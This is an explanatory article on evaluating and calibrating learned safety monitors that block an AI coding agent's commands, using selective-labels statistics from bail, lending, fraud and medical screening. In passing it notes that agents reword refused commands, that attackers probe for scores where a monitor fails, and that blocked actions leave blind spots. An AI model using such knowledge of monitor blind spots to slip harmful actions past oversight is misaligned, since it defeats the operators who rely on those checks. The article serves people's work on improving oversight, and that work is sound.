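# Calibrating a learned safety monitor on behavior it has already filtered

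## What a monitor no longer sees once it blocks actions

A safety monitor for an AI agent is a learned model that scores each action the agent proposes, then allows or blocks it. The agent is usually a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and send data over a network, and it occasionally deletes or publishes something nobody asked it to touch. Developers use a monitor because people who must approve every step tend to stop reading what they approve. They need data to set up the monitor and later to test and improve it, and the most plentiful data come from the actions it has already scored. These data are incomplete because a blocked action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, and an allowed action may run without anyone checking on it afterwards. Lenders, card companies, tax authorities and courts faced the same problem long before AI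 agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### From a proposed command to a line in the log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor in a commercial product. Claude Code is a programming agent that works largely through shell commands, which are lines of text that the operating system executes. In one incident, a user asked it to clean up old branches (side versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The monitor would now receive that command before it runs, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. It does not receive the agent's commentary, which might bias its decision, or the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. It should block this deletion, since the request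 was vague and the damage irreversible. The agent is then told why the command was refused and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the human what to do.

The monitor judges actions proposed by an AI system, called the monitored policy. In machine learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses actions. The proposal stream is every action the monitored policy proposes, whether or not the monitor blocks it.

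Many monitors score an action before deciding whether to block it. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, a small language model gives each action a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, by default 0.5. *ORBIT* logs every score, so an experimenter can later work out which of the logged actions a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7 would have stopped. But the scores don't show what the blocked actions would have done. In *G-CARB* (2026), a method for limiting the harm an agent can do over a whole run, the gate has the history and the proposed action when it decides, but the observation that the action returns is available only after execution, so a blocked action never produces one. The filtered log is the record that remains after the monitor has acted, with some outcomes or reviews missing because of its decisions.

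### An example with 100,000 proposals

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 would do harm if they ran. The monitor blocks 2,000 of the actions, including 800 of the harmful ones. In practice, nobody would know all of these numbers.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Allowed | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| All proposals | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

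Three rates describe the monitor:

- Recall is the share of harmful proposals that it blocks: 800 / 1,000 = 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, or false-negative rate.
- Precision is the share of blocks that were right: 800 / 2,000 = 40%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless proposals that it blocks: 1,200 / 99,000, about 1.2%.

The monitor's 1,200 false alarms give it a false-alarm rate of 1.2% but a precision of only 40%, because harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. At that ratio, wrongly flagging 1.2% of harmless proposals produces more false alarms than there are harmful actions to catch.

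The log of executed actions has 98,000 entries, 200 of them harmful, which gives a harm rate of 0.2%, while the true rate among proposals is 1%. The 0.2% correctly measures how often the agent and the monitor together let harm happen, but it underestimates how often the agent attempts harm. The log is also not enough to calculate the monitor's miss rate, which is the 200 misses divided by all harmful proposals. Those include the harmful actions among the 2,000 blocks, which the log doesn't record. If only 50 of the blocked actions had been harmful, the miss rate would be 200 / 250, or 80%, and the log would be the same.

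Counting blocks doesn't help much either. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks requests to Uber's customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. The system tracks allow and block rates for each agent. According to the paper, these rates are not estimates of false positives or false negatives, which require cases with known labels or independent adjudication. The 2% block rate in the example would be the same if every block were a mistake.

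### Outcomes nobody can observe, reviews nobody made

A label, in machine learning, is the recorded right answer for a case. The filtered log can lack two different kinds.

An outcome label records what an action did, so it can exist only if the action ran. Research on bail gave this missing-data problem its name. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 New York defendants whom judges had either released before trial or kept in jail. The judges released 73.6%, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. No such figure exists for the jailed defendants, because they had no opportunity to miss court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by the same researchers, called such data selectively labeled because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*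 (2020) makes the same point about lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays or defaults only if it makes the loan.

The cases a filter blocks can outnumber the ones it lets through. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud-blocking system at eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million that older models and rules had blocked. Approved payments eventually get labels because defrauded cardholders dispute the charges, but the blocked payments, nearly two thirds of the training data, never do.

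A model trained only on the labeled cases estimates the chance of an outcome for a narrower set of cases than its designers may have intended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize this in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the features of a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 the decision that reveals the outcome. The designer wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the features, but the data yield P(Y | X, D = 1), the same chance among cases that an earlier decision-maker selected. For a monitor, that is the chance of harm among commands it allowed.

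Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, but most of them require overlap (also called positivity or support), which means that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. A monitor with a fixed threshold violates it, because an action that scores 0.9 against a threshold of 0.5 never runs and so never gets a label.

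An operator can use recorded outcomes to evaluate a stricter monitor but not a laxer one, because the extra commands a laxer monitor would allow were blocked. Kleinberg and colleagues had a similar problem. They could say with confidence what would have happened had judges jailed more people, because the record showed what those people did when free, but the effect of releasing more people was hard to estimate. Likewise, the operator can look up how many of the 200 known harms a lower threshold would have caught, and how many harmless commands it would have stopped.

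A review label is a person's or a model's judgment that an action is harmful, so it exists only if someone reviewed the action. When a monitor decides what gets reviewed, the actions it doesn't flag mostly lack these labels. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns for the likelihood of a significant correction, and a high score raises the chance of an ordinary audit, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Evaders with low scores mostly go unexamined, except through a separate program that selects roughly 15,000 returns a year at random. Content moderators who work through a queue of flagged posts and security staff who open only the alerts a system sends them also miss harmful actions that weren't flagged.

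If the reviewers in the example read only the 2,000 blocked commands, they find 800 harmful ones and correctly report a precision of 40%. But they also calculate a recall of 100%, because the monitor blocked every harmful action they know about, and a false-alarm rate of 100%, because the only harmless actions they have read are the 1,200 it blocked by mistake. This is the extreme case of a result that Cook (2016) proved in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*. For any classifier whose test cases are selected by its own scores, the recall and false-alarm rate measured at a fixed threshold above the cutoff for inclusion are both too high.

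One system can have both gaps at once. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in anti-fraud departments, drawing on experience at Booking.com. These departments get their labels from investigators, who have limited time and overlook well-hidden fraud, and from outside parties such as card issuers, whose notices can take weeks to arrive. When a payment is blocked automatically, no outside notice follows, so the department is left with what the paper calls "merely a suspicion" that the payment was fraudulent.

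A coding agent's operator is arguably worse off, because no card issuer reports the harms that the monitor missed. A command that copies a secret key to a stranger's server can return the same success message as an ordinary upload, so someone has to investigate to discover the harm. *LiSA* (2026), a method for improving agent monitors after deployment, assumes that failures are sparse and that feedback arrives as occasional user reports. The example is therefore already optimistic in assuming that all 200 harms are known. If users notice and report a quarter of them, the log has 50, and the apparent harm rate drops to 0.05%.

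### A blocked command can still be read

When a monitor blocks an AI agent's command, the exact text of the command survives, usually with the conversation that led to it, and a person or a stronger model can judge it without running it. That judgment is still a substitute for observing the outcome, but a much better one than in bail or lending. Whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid depends on years of that person's life, while what a command would have done depends mostly on the command and the state of some computers at one moment.

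Part of the problem is that the text of a command can leave out the context needed to judge it. In git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, a one-line "push" sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes, and the company's monitor now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A reviewer who reads only the command weeks later may be unable to tell whether it was a leak.

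Reviewers also miss problems in the cases they review. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Internal Revenue Service corrects the results of its random audits for evasion that its examiners failed to detect. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, trained examiners who had the returns in hand found only about half of the lost tax. The larger figure may be off, because it relies on a statistical technique and the agency had not analyzed why its examiners miss so much.

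When the reviewer is another model, it may agree with the monitor because both make the same mistakes. Pal and colleagues withhold the monitor's decision from their judge model. People then adjudicate the cases where judge and monitor disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, before any of these cases count in the reported error rates. Fraud teams often have weaker evidence. Qu and colleagues let a language model write the rule that rewards or penalizes blocks of payments whose outcomes are unknown. The final rule uses the newest risk model's score as its measure of confidence, and that score is a model's estimate rather than an observed outcome. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares a similar stand-in label with the true labels in a replay of payments. The stand-in led to the same broad choice of which blocks to lift, and recall rose by 12.3 points, against 15.0 with the true labels. The paper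 adds that this agreement does not establish how any individual blocked payment would have turned out.

A medical paper offers a sensible way to handle such labels. After some treatment decisions, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses doctors' guesses for those patients. It evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcomes are known, so that guesses aren't mistaken for observations.

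Blocking an agent's action changes what it proposes next, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with loan applicants. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent receives feedback when an action is blocked and proposes a revised action from the same state. The log may then contain three rewordings of one forbidden command, none of which the agent would have proposed had the original gone through, and it will not contain whatever the original would have led to. The figure of 100,000 assumes a fixed stream of proposals, but the monitor's blocks partly determine what the agent proposes.

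### Calibration and the circle

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. The older one refers to a property of the scores. Tax and colleagues define it as an approximate match between a model's score and the probability that the case is positive, so about 30% of all actions that score 0.3 should be harmful. Checking this requires labels at every score level, but a filtered log has no outcomes for actions that scored above the threshold. The operator can therefore verify the scores only below it. The match can also worsen as users, attackers or the monitored policy change. This is called calibration drift, and the log has no outcomes that would reveal it above the threshold.

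The other meaning of calibration is choosing the threshold from data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts n known violations by score and sets the threshold low enough that only a tolerated share of them falls below it. For a single decision, with 999 known violations and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 200th-lowest score. For a run of many decisions, the procedure divides the tolerance among them. The miss-rate guarantee requires that the known violations be exchangeable with future ones, meaning roughly that they are a fair draw from the same source. Violations from a filtered log don't meet this requirement, because the monitor's earlier decisions determined which violations became known.

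This closes a circle:

1. Score: the monitor assigns each proposal a number.
2. Block: proposals at or above the threshold do not run.
3. Record: the log keeps outcomes for what ran and reviews for what somebody checked.
4. Retune: the operator uses the log to choose a new threshold or train a new monitor, and the next round of scoring begins.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same loop for loans and bail. A decision-maker publishes a model, observes people's features, sees outcomes only for those it accepts, and publishes again. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the core problem is that evaluation data come from the decision system one hopes to improve.

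The operator can draw different wrong conclusions from this circle, depending on what they record in the third step. All four rows below describe the same monitor on the same 100,000 proposals.

| What counts as the record | Harmful share | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full truth | 1% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Executed actions only | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewed blocks only | 40% | 100% | 100% |
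| Executed actions, with every block counted as harmful | 2.2% | 91% | 0% |

To the operator who has only the reviewed blocks, recall appears to be 100%. Users complain about false alarms and a recall of 80% would be acceptable, so the operator raises the threshold until the monitor catches 640 of the 800 known harmful actions. If the next 100,000 proposals resemble the last, the monitor will miss another 160 harmful actions on top of the 200 it already missed. The operator will estimate recall at 80% when it is actually 64%.

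*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the approach in the last row of the table as common practice in fraud detection, though it looks like the most careless of the four. Companies treat what they blocked as confirmed fraud when they train the next model. In the example, this labels 1,200 harmless commands as harmful in the training data, and the next monitor learns to block more like them.

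## Theory: what a filtered log can and cannot establish

An operator who counts every blocked action as harmful is guessing 2,000 missing outcomes. The economist Charles Manski has argued since 1989 for starting without such guesses. His method computes the answer for every possible set of missing outcomes and reports the range. For a monitor's recall, that range is so wide that the log of outcomes is close to useless on its own, though some other questions can be answered exactly from the same log.

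### Bounds without assumptions

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the method with the law of total probability. Applied to a monitor, the law splits the harm rate into a part for actions that ran and a part for actions that the monitor blocked:

P(harm) = P(harm | ran) × P(ran) + P(harm | blocked) × P(blocked)

In the example of 100,000 proposals, the log supplies three of the four terms on the right: the harm rate among executed actions (200 / 98,000), the share of proposals that ran (98%), and the share that were blocked (2%). The fourth term, the harm rate among blocked actions, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall harm rate lies between 0.2% and 2.2%. This interval is 2 percentage points wide, which equals the share of proposals whose outcomes are missing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*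 (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) shows that the two are always equal for a yes-or-no outcome.

The log leaves a much wider range for recall than for the harm rate. If H of the 2,000 blocked actions were harmful, recall is H / (H + 200), which runs from 0% when H is 0 to 2,000 / 2,200, or 91%, when H is 2,000. The range is wide because recall is an average over harmful proposals only, and the blocked actions could make up anywhere from 0% to 91% of those. The harm rate is an average over all 100,000 proposals, so 2,000 unknown cases can change it by at most 2 percentage points.

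| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate among proposals | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Recall | 0% | 91% | 80% |
| Precision | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

These ranges are "sharp", as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of the field, uses the term. Every value inside a sharp range fits the data, so no analysis of the same log can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

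A longer log doesn't help either. With ten million proposals there would be 200,000 blocks, and recall would still lie between 0% and 91%. Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Missing outcomes are an identification problem, and Dominitz and Manski stress that only a different type of data or an assumption can reduce it.

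The usual assumption that data are missing at random is unreasonable for a monitor, because it implies that blocked actions are harmful no more often than allowed ones. About 4 of the 2,000 blocked actions would then be harmful, and recall would be 2%, the same as for a monitor that blocks 2% of actions at random. A weaker and more believable assumption is that harm doesn't become rarer as the score rises. If 5% of the executed actions scoring just under the threshold turned out harmful, then at least 5% of the blocked actions, or 100, were harmful too, and recall is at least 100 / 300, or 33%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

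Such ranges can be wide, but narrowing them requires an assumption, which should be stated. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful.

For AI agents, reviews of the blocked commands are one such type of data. Suppose reviewers judge 800 of the 2,000 blocked commands harmful, and the operator trusts that count to within 200. Then between 600 and 1,000 of the blocked commands were harmful, and recall is between 75% and 83%. This doesn't contradict the result about the log, because the reviewers know what commands do, and no record of executed actions contains that knowledge.

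### Overlap, and why a fixed threshold breaks it

Most methods that do produce a single number from selectively labeled data need two conditions. One is that the decision to label depends only on recorded features, so that among cases with the same features, labeled and unlabeled ones are alike. The other is overlap. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, state it in a strict form. Let D = 1 mean that an outcome gets recorded and X stand for the features of the case. There must be some fixed δ > 0 such that

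P(D = 1 | X = x) ≥ δ

for practically every x that occurs. The floor δ matters because a common correction weights each labeled case by one over its chance of a label, and a chance near zero makes that weight enormous.

If X is the monitor's score, a fixed threshold of 0.5 makes this probability 1 below the threshold and 0 at or above it, so no δ above zero works. Weighting can't help with the 2,000 blocks because none of them are labeled.

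A monitor fully satisfies the other condition because it decides by the recorded score alone. Judges and loan officers violate it because they act on unrecorded impressions, but they disagree with each other, so many kinds of case have some chance of getting a label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a repair for regions without overlap. Where experts almost never select a case (an estimated chance below 5% in their experiments), they use the experts' decision not to select it as the label. They tested this on the first referral for each child in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In a version with partly simulated labels, call workers were right about every case they confidently screened out. A model trained only on investigated cases failed to generalize to these screened-out cases, and a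 test restricted to investigated cases did not reveal the failure.

The repair suits experts better than monitors. When many call workers independently refuse the same kind of case, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. A monitor with a fixed threshold is consistent by construction, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right. In the example, the repair labels all 2,000 blocks harmful and produces a recall of 91%, the top of the worst-case range.

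### Stricter and looser candidates

Operators usually care less about recall itself than about whether to replace the monitor. Some comparisons between the monitor and a candidate replacement don't require the missing labels.

Take a stricter threshold of 0.3, and suppose it would have stopped another 3,000 of the executed actions, including 120 of the 200 known harms. All 3,000 ran, so the operator can count both sides: 120 fewer harms for 2,880 more false alarms. The miss rate is still unknown for both thresholds, since it is 200 / (200 + H) for the old one and 80 / (200 + H) for the new one. But H cancels when one divides the second by the first. The stricter threshold misses 40% as many harmful actions as the old one, whatever the blocks contained. (The count again takes the proposals as fixed.)

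A looser threshold of 0.7 might release 1,500 of the 2,000 blocked actions. None of those actions ran, so the total number of harms let through could be anywhere from 200 to 1,700. Bail researchers narrow this kind of range with a method called contraction, which compares lenient and strict judges, but no such comparison is possible with one fixed threshold.

Retraining usually produces a monitor that is stricter on some actions and looser on others. Suppose the new monitor also blocks 2,000 actions, including 1,700 that the old one blocked. The other 300 ran under the old monitor, and 60 of them did harm. The new monitor also allows 300 actions that the old one blocked, and since these never ran, the log doesn't show how many would have done harm. The new monitor would therefore let through between 140 and 440 harms, compared with 200 for the old one, so the log can't establish which is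 better. A new monitor is certain to let through fewer harms if the known harms it newly blocks outnumber the previously blocked actions it allows, which in this example would mean allowing fewer than 60.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study decision rules that affect two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions and fairness by whether both groups receive each decision equally often. They test whether the existing rule could achieve one of the best possible tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness for some values of the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. It is therefore possible to firmly recommend changing the rule even when the missing outcomes prevent anyone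 from knowing how accurate either rule is.

Scoring the old and new monitors on whatever labels are available, as many operators would, can favor the new one. Cook simulated this comparison using the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier with a true area of 0.830 chose which half of the cases to label. Measured on that half, its area fell to 0.719, because the cases it could most easily tell apart were no longer both present. A rival with the same true area, whose scores were unrelated to the first classifier's, appeared to reach 0.936, a gap of 0.217 between two equally good classifiers. When the rival's scores correlated with the first classifier's, the comparison could favor the first classifier instead.

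### Verification bias

The calculations so far assume, optimistically, that the operator knows about all 200 harms among the executed actions. An operator who has reviewed every block but no allowed action knows of 800 harmful proposals. Any number of the 98,000 allowed actions could also be harmful, so recall could be anywhere from 0.8% to 100%.

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients who screened positive. An accuracy figure computed only from biopsied patients is therefore biased. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

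*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5 cancers. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so about 50 of the 400 probably have cancer. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers, which lowers the scan's estimated detection rate to 57%.

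For a monitor, suppose reviewers check all 2,000 blocks and a random 1% of the allowed actions:

| | Reviewed | Harmful | Harmless | Each reviewed case stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Allowed | 980 | 2 | 978 | 100 |

Pooling the reviewed cases gives a recall of 800 / 802, or 99.8%, and a specificity, the share of harmless actions that the monitor allows, of 978 / 2,178, or 45%. The monitor seems to catch nearly every harmful action but also to block more than half of the harmless ones.

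The correction estimates the harmful share separately for blocked and allowed actions, then applies each share to the full count:

recall = (harmful share of blocks × number of blocks) / (the same + harmful share of audited allowed actions × number of allowed actions)

The numerator of recall is 0.4 × 2,000 = 800. The denominator adds (2 / 980) × 98,000 = 200 to that, so recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The same weights give a specificity of 97,800 / 99,000, or 98.8%. Both figures match the true values.

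The correction works because the auditors drew the 980 cases at random. It requires that only the monitor's decision influenced which cases were reviewed. If the 980 had instead been actions that users complained about, 50 of them harmful, the formula would multiply those 50 by 100, giving estimates of 5,000 missed harms and 14% recall. An operator with several monitors in sequence can calculate a share for each combination of verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a study of prostate screening, describes this for three tests.

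### What rare harm does to sample sizes

The corrected recall of 80% depends on two finds. The same calculation would have given 89% with one find and 73% with three. By chance alone, about one audit in seven of this size would find nothing, and its operator would report 100% recall. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 finds in 980 runs from about 0.025% to 0.74% of allowed actions, which corresponds to recall between 53% and 97%.

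Cronin and Vickers found this mistake in a 2004 study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 100%, because none of the patients who tested negative and had the follow-up examination turned out to be ill. If one had been ill, the figure would have been 70%. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate depend on a handful of patients. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 patients with a tenth of them verified. The corrected accuracy was about right on average but as imprecise as in a fully verified study of 100 patients, and the computed 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

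Random audits that find no harm still put an upper limit on the share of allowed actions that are harmful. If that share is p, the chance that n audits all find nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of roughly 3 / n. A thousand clean audits are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which in the example is up to 293 missed harms against 800 caught. Lowering the limit to 0.02%, or about 20 missed harms, takes 15,000 clean audits. Estimating a rate of 0.2% to within a quarter of its value requires finding about 60 harmful actions, which takes about 30,000 audits.

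Auditors can save some of this work by checking high-scoring allowed actions more often, as long as they record each action's chance of selection. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 5,000 allowed actions with the highest scores, and auditors use half of their 980 audits on those actions. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 140 to about 100. The gain is modest because the other 50 misses are spread over 93,000 actions that the monitor scores as safe. These misses are arguably the ones an operator most wants to find.

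Reviewers' mistakes matter more than usual at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly label one in 500 harmless actions as harmful, auditing 978 harmless actions produces about two false positives, and the audit's count of misses is then twice the true count.

### A model that fits and can't be checked

The operator could fit a curve relating harm to score where outcomes exist, then extend it to the missing region, where they don't. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows the uses and limits of this approach.

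Schultzberg works at Spotify, and his gate handles changes to AI products. Before a change goes live, an offline test called an eval estimates how much it improves the product's answers. If the measured gain X is high enough, the gate ships the change without further testing, and if X is low enough, the gate kills it. Changes in between go to an A/B test, which gives the change to a random subset of users and measures its real effect. In his example of a customer-support agent, the gate ships changes with X above +2.94 percentage points and kills those with X below −3.02. Once the gate is running, the team learns the real effects only of changes between these thresholds.

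The hopeful part of Proposition A.8 assumes that eval gains (X) and real effects follow a joint normal distribution. The average real effect is then a straight line in X, with the same scatter everywhere. Since the gate picks changes by X alone, the selection doesn't change this line. The tested changes in the middle are therefore enough to identify the model's parameters, which are the line's slope, its intercept and the scatter. These determine the risk that a shipped change does harm.

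The discouraging result is that the team's data cannot show whether the line continues past the shipping threshold. For any failure rate r from 0 to 100%, Schultzberg constructs a world that matches the model below the threshold. Above it, a change hurts users with probability r and helps them otherwise. The team records X for every change but real effects only for the middle region, so its data have the same distribution in this world as in the model's. Any statistical test therefore raises the alarm equally often in both worlds and cannot detect the failure, however long the team collects data.

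Suppose a monitor blocks actions that score 0.5 or higher, and two curves of harm against score agree at every score below that. If the curve keeps climbing above 0.5, so that 40% of the blocked actions are harmful, the monitor's recall is 80%. If it flattens out and only 5% are harmful, recall is 33%. Both curves produce the same log of outcomes. Cook's correction for classifiers tested on cases they selected also depends on an assumption about the unobserved outcomes. It assumes a joint normal distribution, and it recovers the true area under the ROC curve, 0.830, in simulations that satisfy this assumption. An analyst can check whether the scores look normal, because every case has a score, but can't check how outcomes behave beyond the cutoff, because the log doesn't contain them.

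The remedy in Proposition A.9 is to run an A/B test anyway on a random fraction of the changes that would ship. These audited changes are a fair sample of everything shipped, so their average effect estimates the average effect of all shipped changes. The team can compare that estimate with the model's prediction, which is +0.38 points in the support-agent example. Any audit rate above zero is enough in principle, but a higher rate detects problems sooner. His simulation of a gate with a gamed eval supports this.

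### From product changes to blocked commands

Schultzberg's gate isn't a safety monitor, and only some of his results apply fully to one. The impossibility result applies fully because its proof requires only a region where the decision rule prevents outcomes from being recorded. The proof doesn't use any facts about products or depend on the normal distribution.

The positive half of the result does not apply well to safety monitors. It assumes that proposals are independent draws from one stable population, but a coding agent rewords what the monitor has just refused, and an attacker looks for the scores at which the monitor fails. Harm is also a rare yes-or-no event, so the relationship may not be linear with constant variance.

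Shipped changes resemble allowed actions that nobody reviews. Auditing either is safe because the change or action was going to happen anyway. Killed changes resemble blocked actions, and auditing the real outcome of either means running something the gate expects to be bad. A company can usually tolerate a worse product for a small share of its users for a while, but a deleted database is much harder to tolerate. Schultzberg also proves that labels far from the tested region give the most information about the slope of the line. For a monitor, these would be the outcomes of the highest-scoring blocked actions, which people would least want to release.

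Each of his audits measures the average effect of a change on many users, so a modest number of them can reveal a bad gate. A review of one allowed action gives only a yes-or-no answer, nearly always no, so this method needs many more reviews.

When an earlier gate has already filtered a log, the standard correction for noise can make a relationship look stronger than it is. Analysts normally expect a narrower range of cases to make a relationship look weaker. In one example, the true strength is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correction applied to the filtered log gives 1. Repairing the estimate requires the old gate's rule, so an operator who replaces a monitor without saving its threshold and scores may be unable to interpret its logs.

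### When the selection used unrecorded information

Schultzberg contrasts his case with the selective labels problem in bail, where judges act on information the data don't contain. In that setting, a model fitted to labeled cases can be wrong for unlabeled cases with identical features, and more data won't correct it.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a severe case in heart disease. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. That label exists only for patients whom doctors sent for an invasive examination. The models' areas under the ROC curve were 0.740 to 0.770 among those patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among the untested. Because nobody knew the untested patients' true diagnoses,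 the 0.381 to 0.478 range uses a stand-in outcome, serious cardiac events within 30 days. The stand-in probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, since models trained only on types of heart attack that show up in the trace still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule and applies to code review as well. Suppose 1% of commands do a kind of harm that doesn't show in the text, and that this is equally true of ordinary-looking and alarming-looking commands. Reviewers open 90% of the alarming ones regardless. They open only 5% of the harmless ordinary ones, but 60% of the harmful ordinary ones, because a colleague mentioned something odd about the project. Among reviewed ordinary commands, the hidden harm then has a frequency of

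(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 10.8%

The rate of this harm among reviewed alarming commands is still 1%. A monitor trained on the reviews therefore estimates that ordinary-looking commands are about eleven times as likely as alarming ones to hide it. But the true rate among unreviewed ordinary commands is 0.4%, lower than for alarming ones. Schubert and colleagues show that a model can make this error even if it estimates risk among the labeled cases perfectly.

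An automatic monitor with a fixed threshold avoids this as long as nobody overrides it, but Claude Code, for example, turns to the user after repeated refusals. Suppose users approve 100 of the 2,000 blocked commands and one does harm. The users presumably approved those commands because they knew them to be safe, so the 100 outcomes are weak evidence about the other 1,900, even though they come from above the threshold and appear to restore overlap. Applying their harm rate to all 2,000 blocked commands would give 20 harmful blocks and a recall of 9%, but neither estimate would be reliable.

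Rambachan and colleagues offer a compromise for such data, provided that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. The analyst states how far unlabeled cases may differ from labeled ones with the same features, and the method gives the narrowest range for recall, false-alarm rate or calibration consistent with that limit. Setting the limit to zero assumes that the data are missing at random, and removing it gives Manski's worst case. If the 1,900 unapproved blocks are between 1 and 50 times as likely to be harmful as the approved ones, they contain between 19 and 950 harmful commands, and recall lies between 9% and 83%.

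One can also run the calculation backwards. One study of loan applications to an Australian bank examined a credit score that seemed more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones, and calculated how different the applicants without recorded outcomes would have to be for that gap to vanish. Similarly, an operator who wants to loosen a threshold could calculate how much more harmful the unapproved blocks would have to be for the change to be a mistake, then ask someone who has read a few of them whether that is plausible.

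## Theory: what happens when a monitor is retrained on its own log

A monitor trained on its predecessor's filtered log can go wrong in four ways. It can repeat the old monitor's mistaken blocks, because blocked actions have no outcomes that could reveal the mistake. It can forget kinds of harm that the old one caught. It can underestimate a risk that the old one controlled using information the new one lacks. It can also learn from behavior that has stopped because the agent has changed. These problems need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, labeling every block as harmful prevents forgetting but makes each mistaken block permanent.

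### Wrong blocks persist

Suppose an operator blocks any type of command whose recorded harm rate exceeds 5%, and updates the rates after every ten runs. A type with a true risk of 1% has about a 10% chance of doing harm at least once in its first ten runs. If it does, its recorded rate is at least 10%, so the monitor blocks it, and the rate never changes because the command never runs again. A type with a true risk of 10% has about a 35% chance of doing no harm in its first ten runs. The monitor then keeps allowing it until later harms push its recorded rate above 5%. The monitor therefore corrects mistaken approvals but not mistaken blocks, so it tends to get stricter with each update.

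*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version for lenders and courts. The decision-maker accepts people whose predicted chance of success reaches a fixed threshold, sees outcomes only for those people, and retrains. An update is "non-exploring" if the new rule accepts nobody the previous rule would have rejected. If the first rule rejects everyone the best rule would reject, and some others too, no series of non-exploring updates can reach the best rule, however much data each round supplies.

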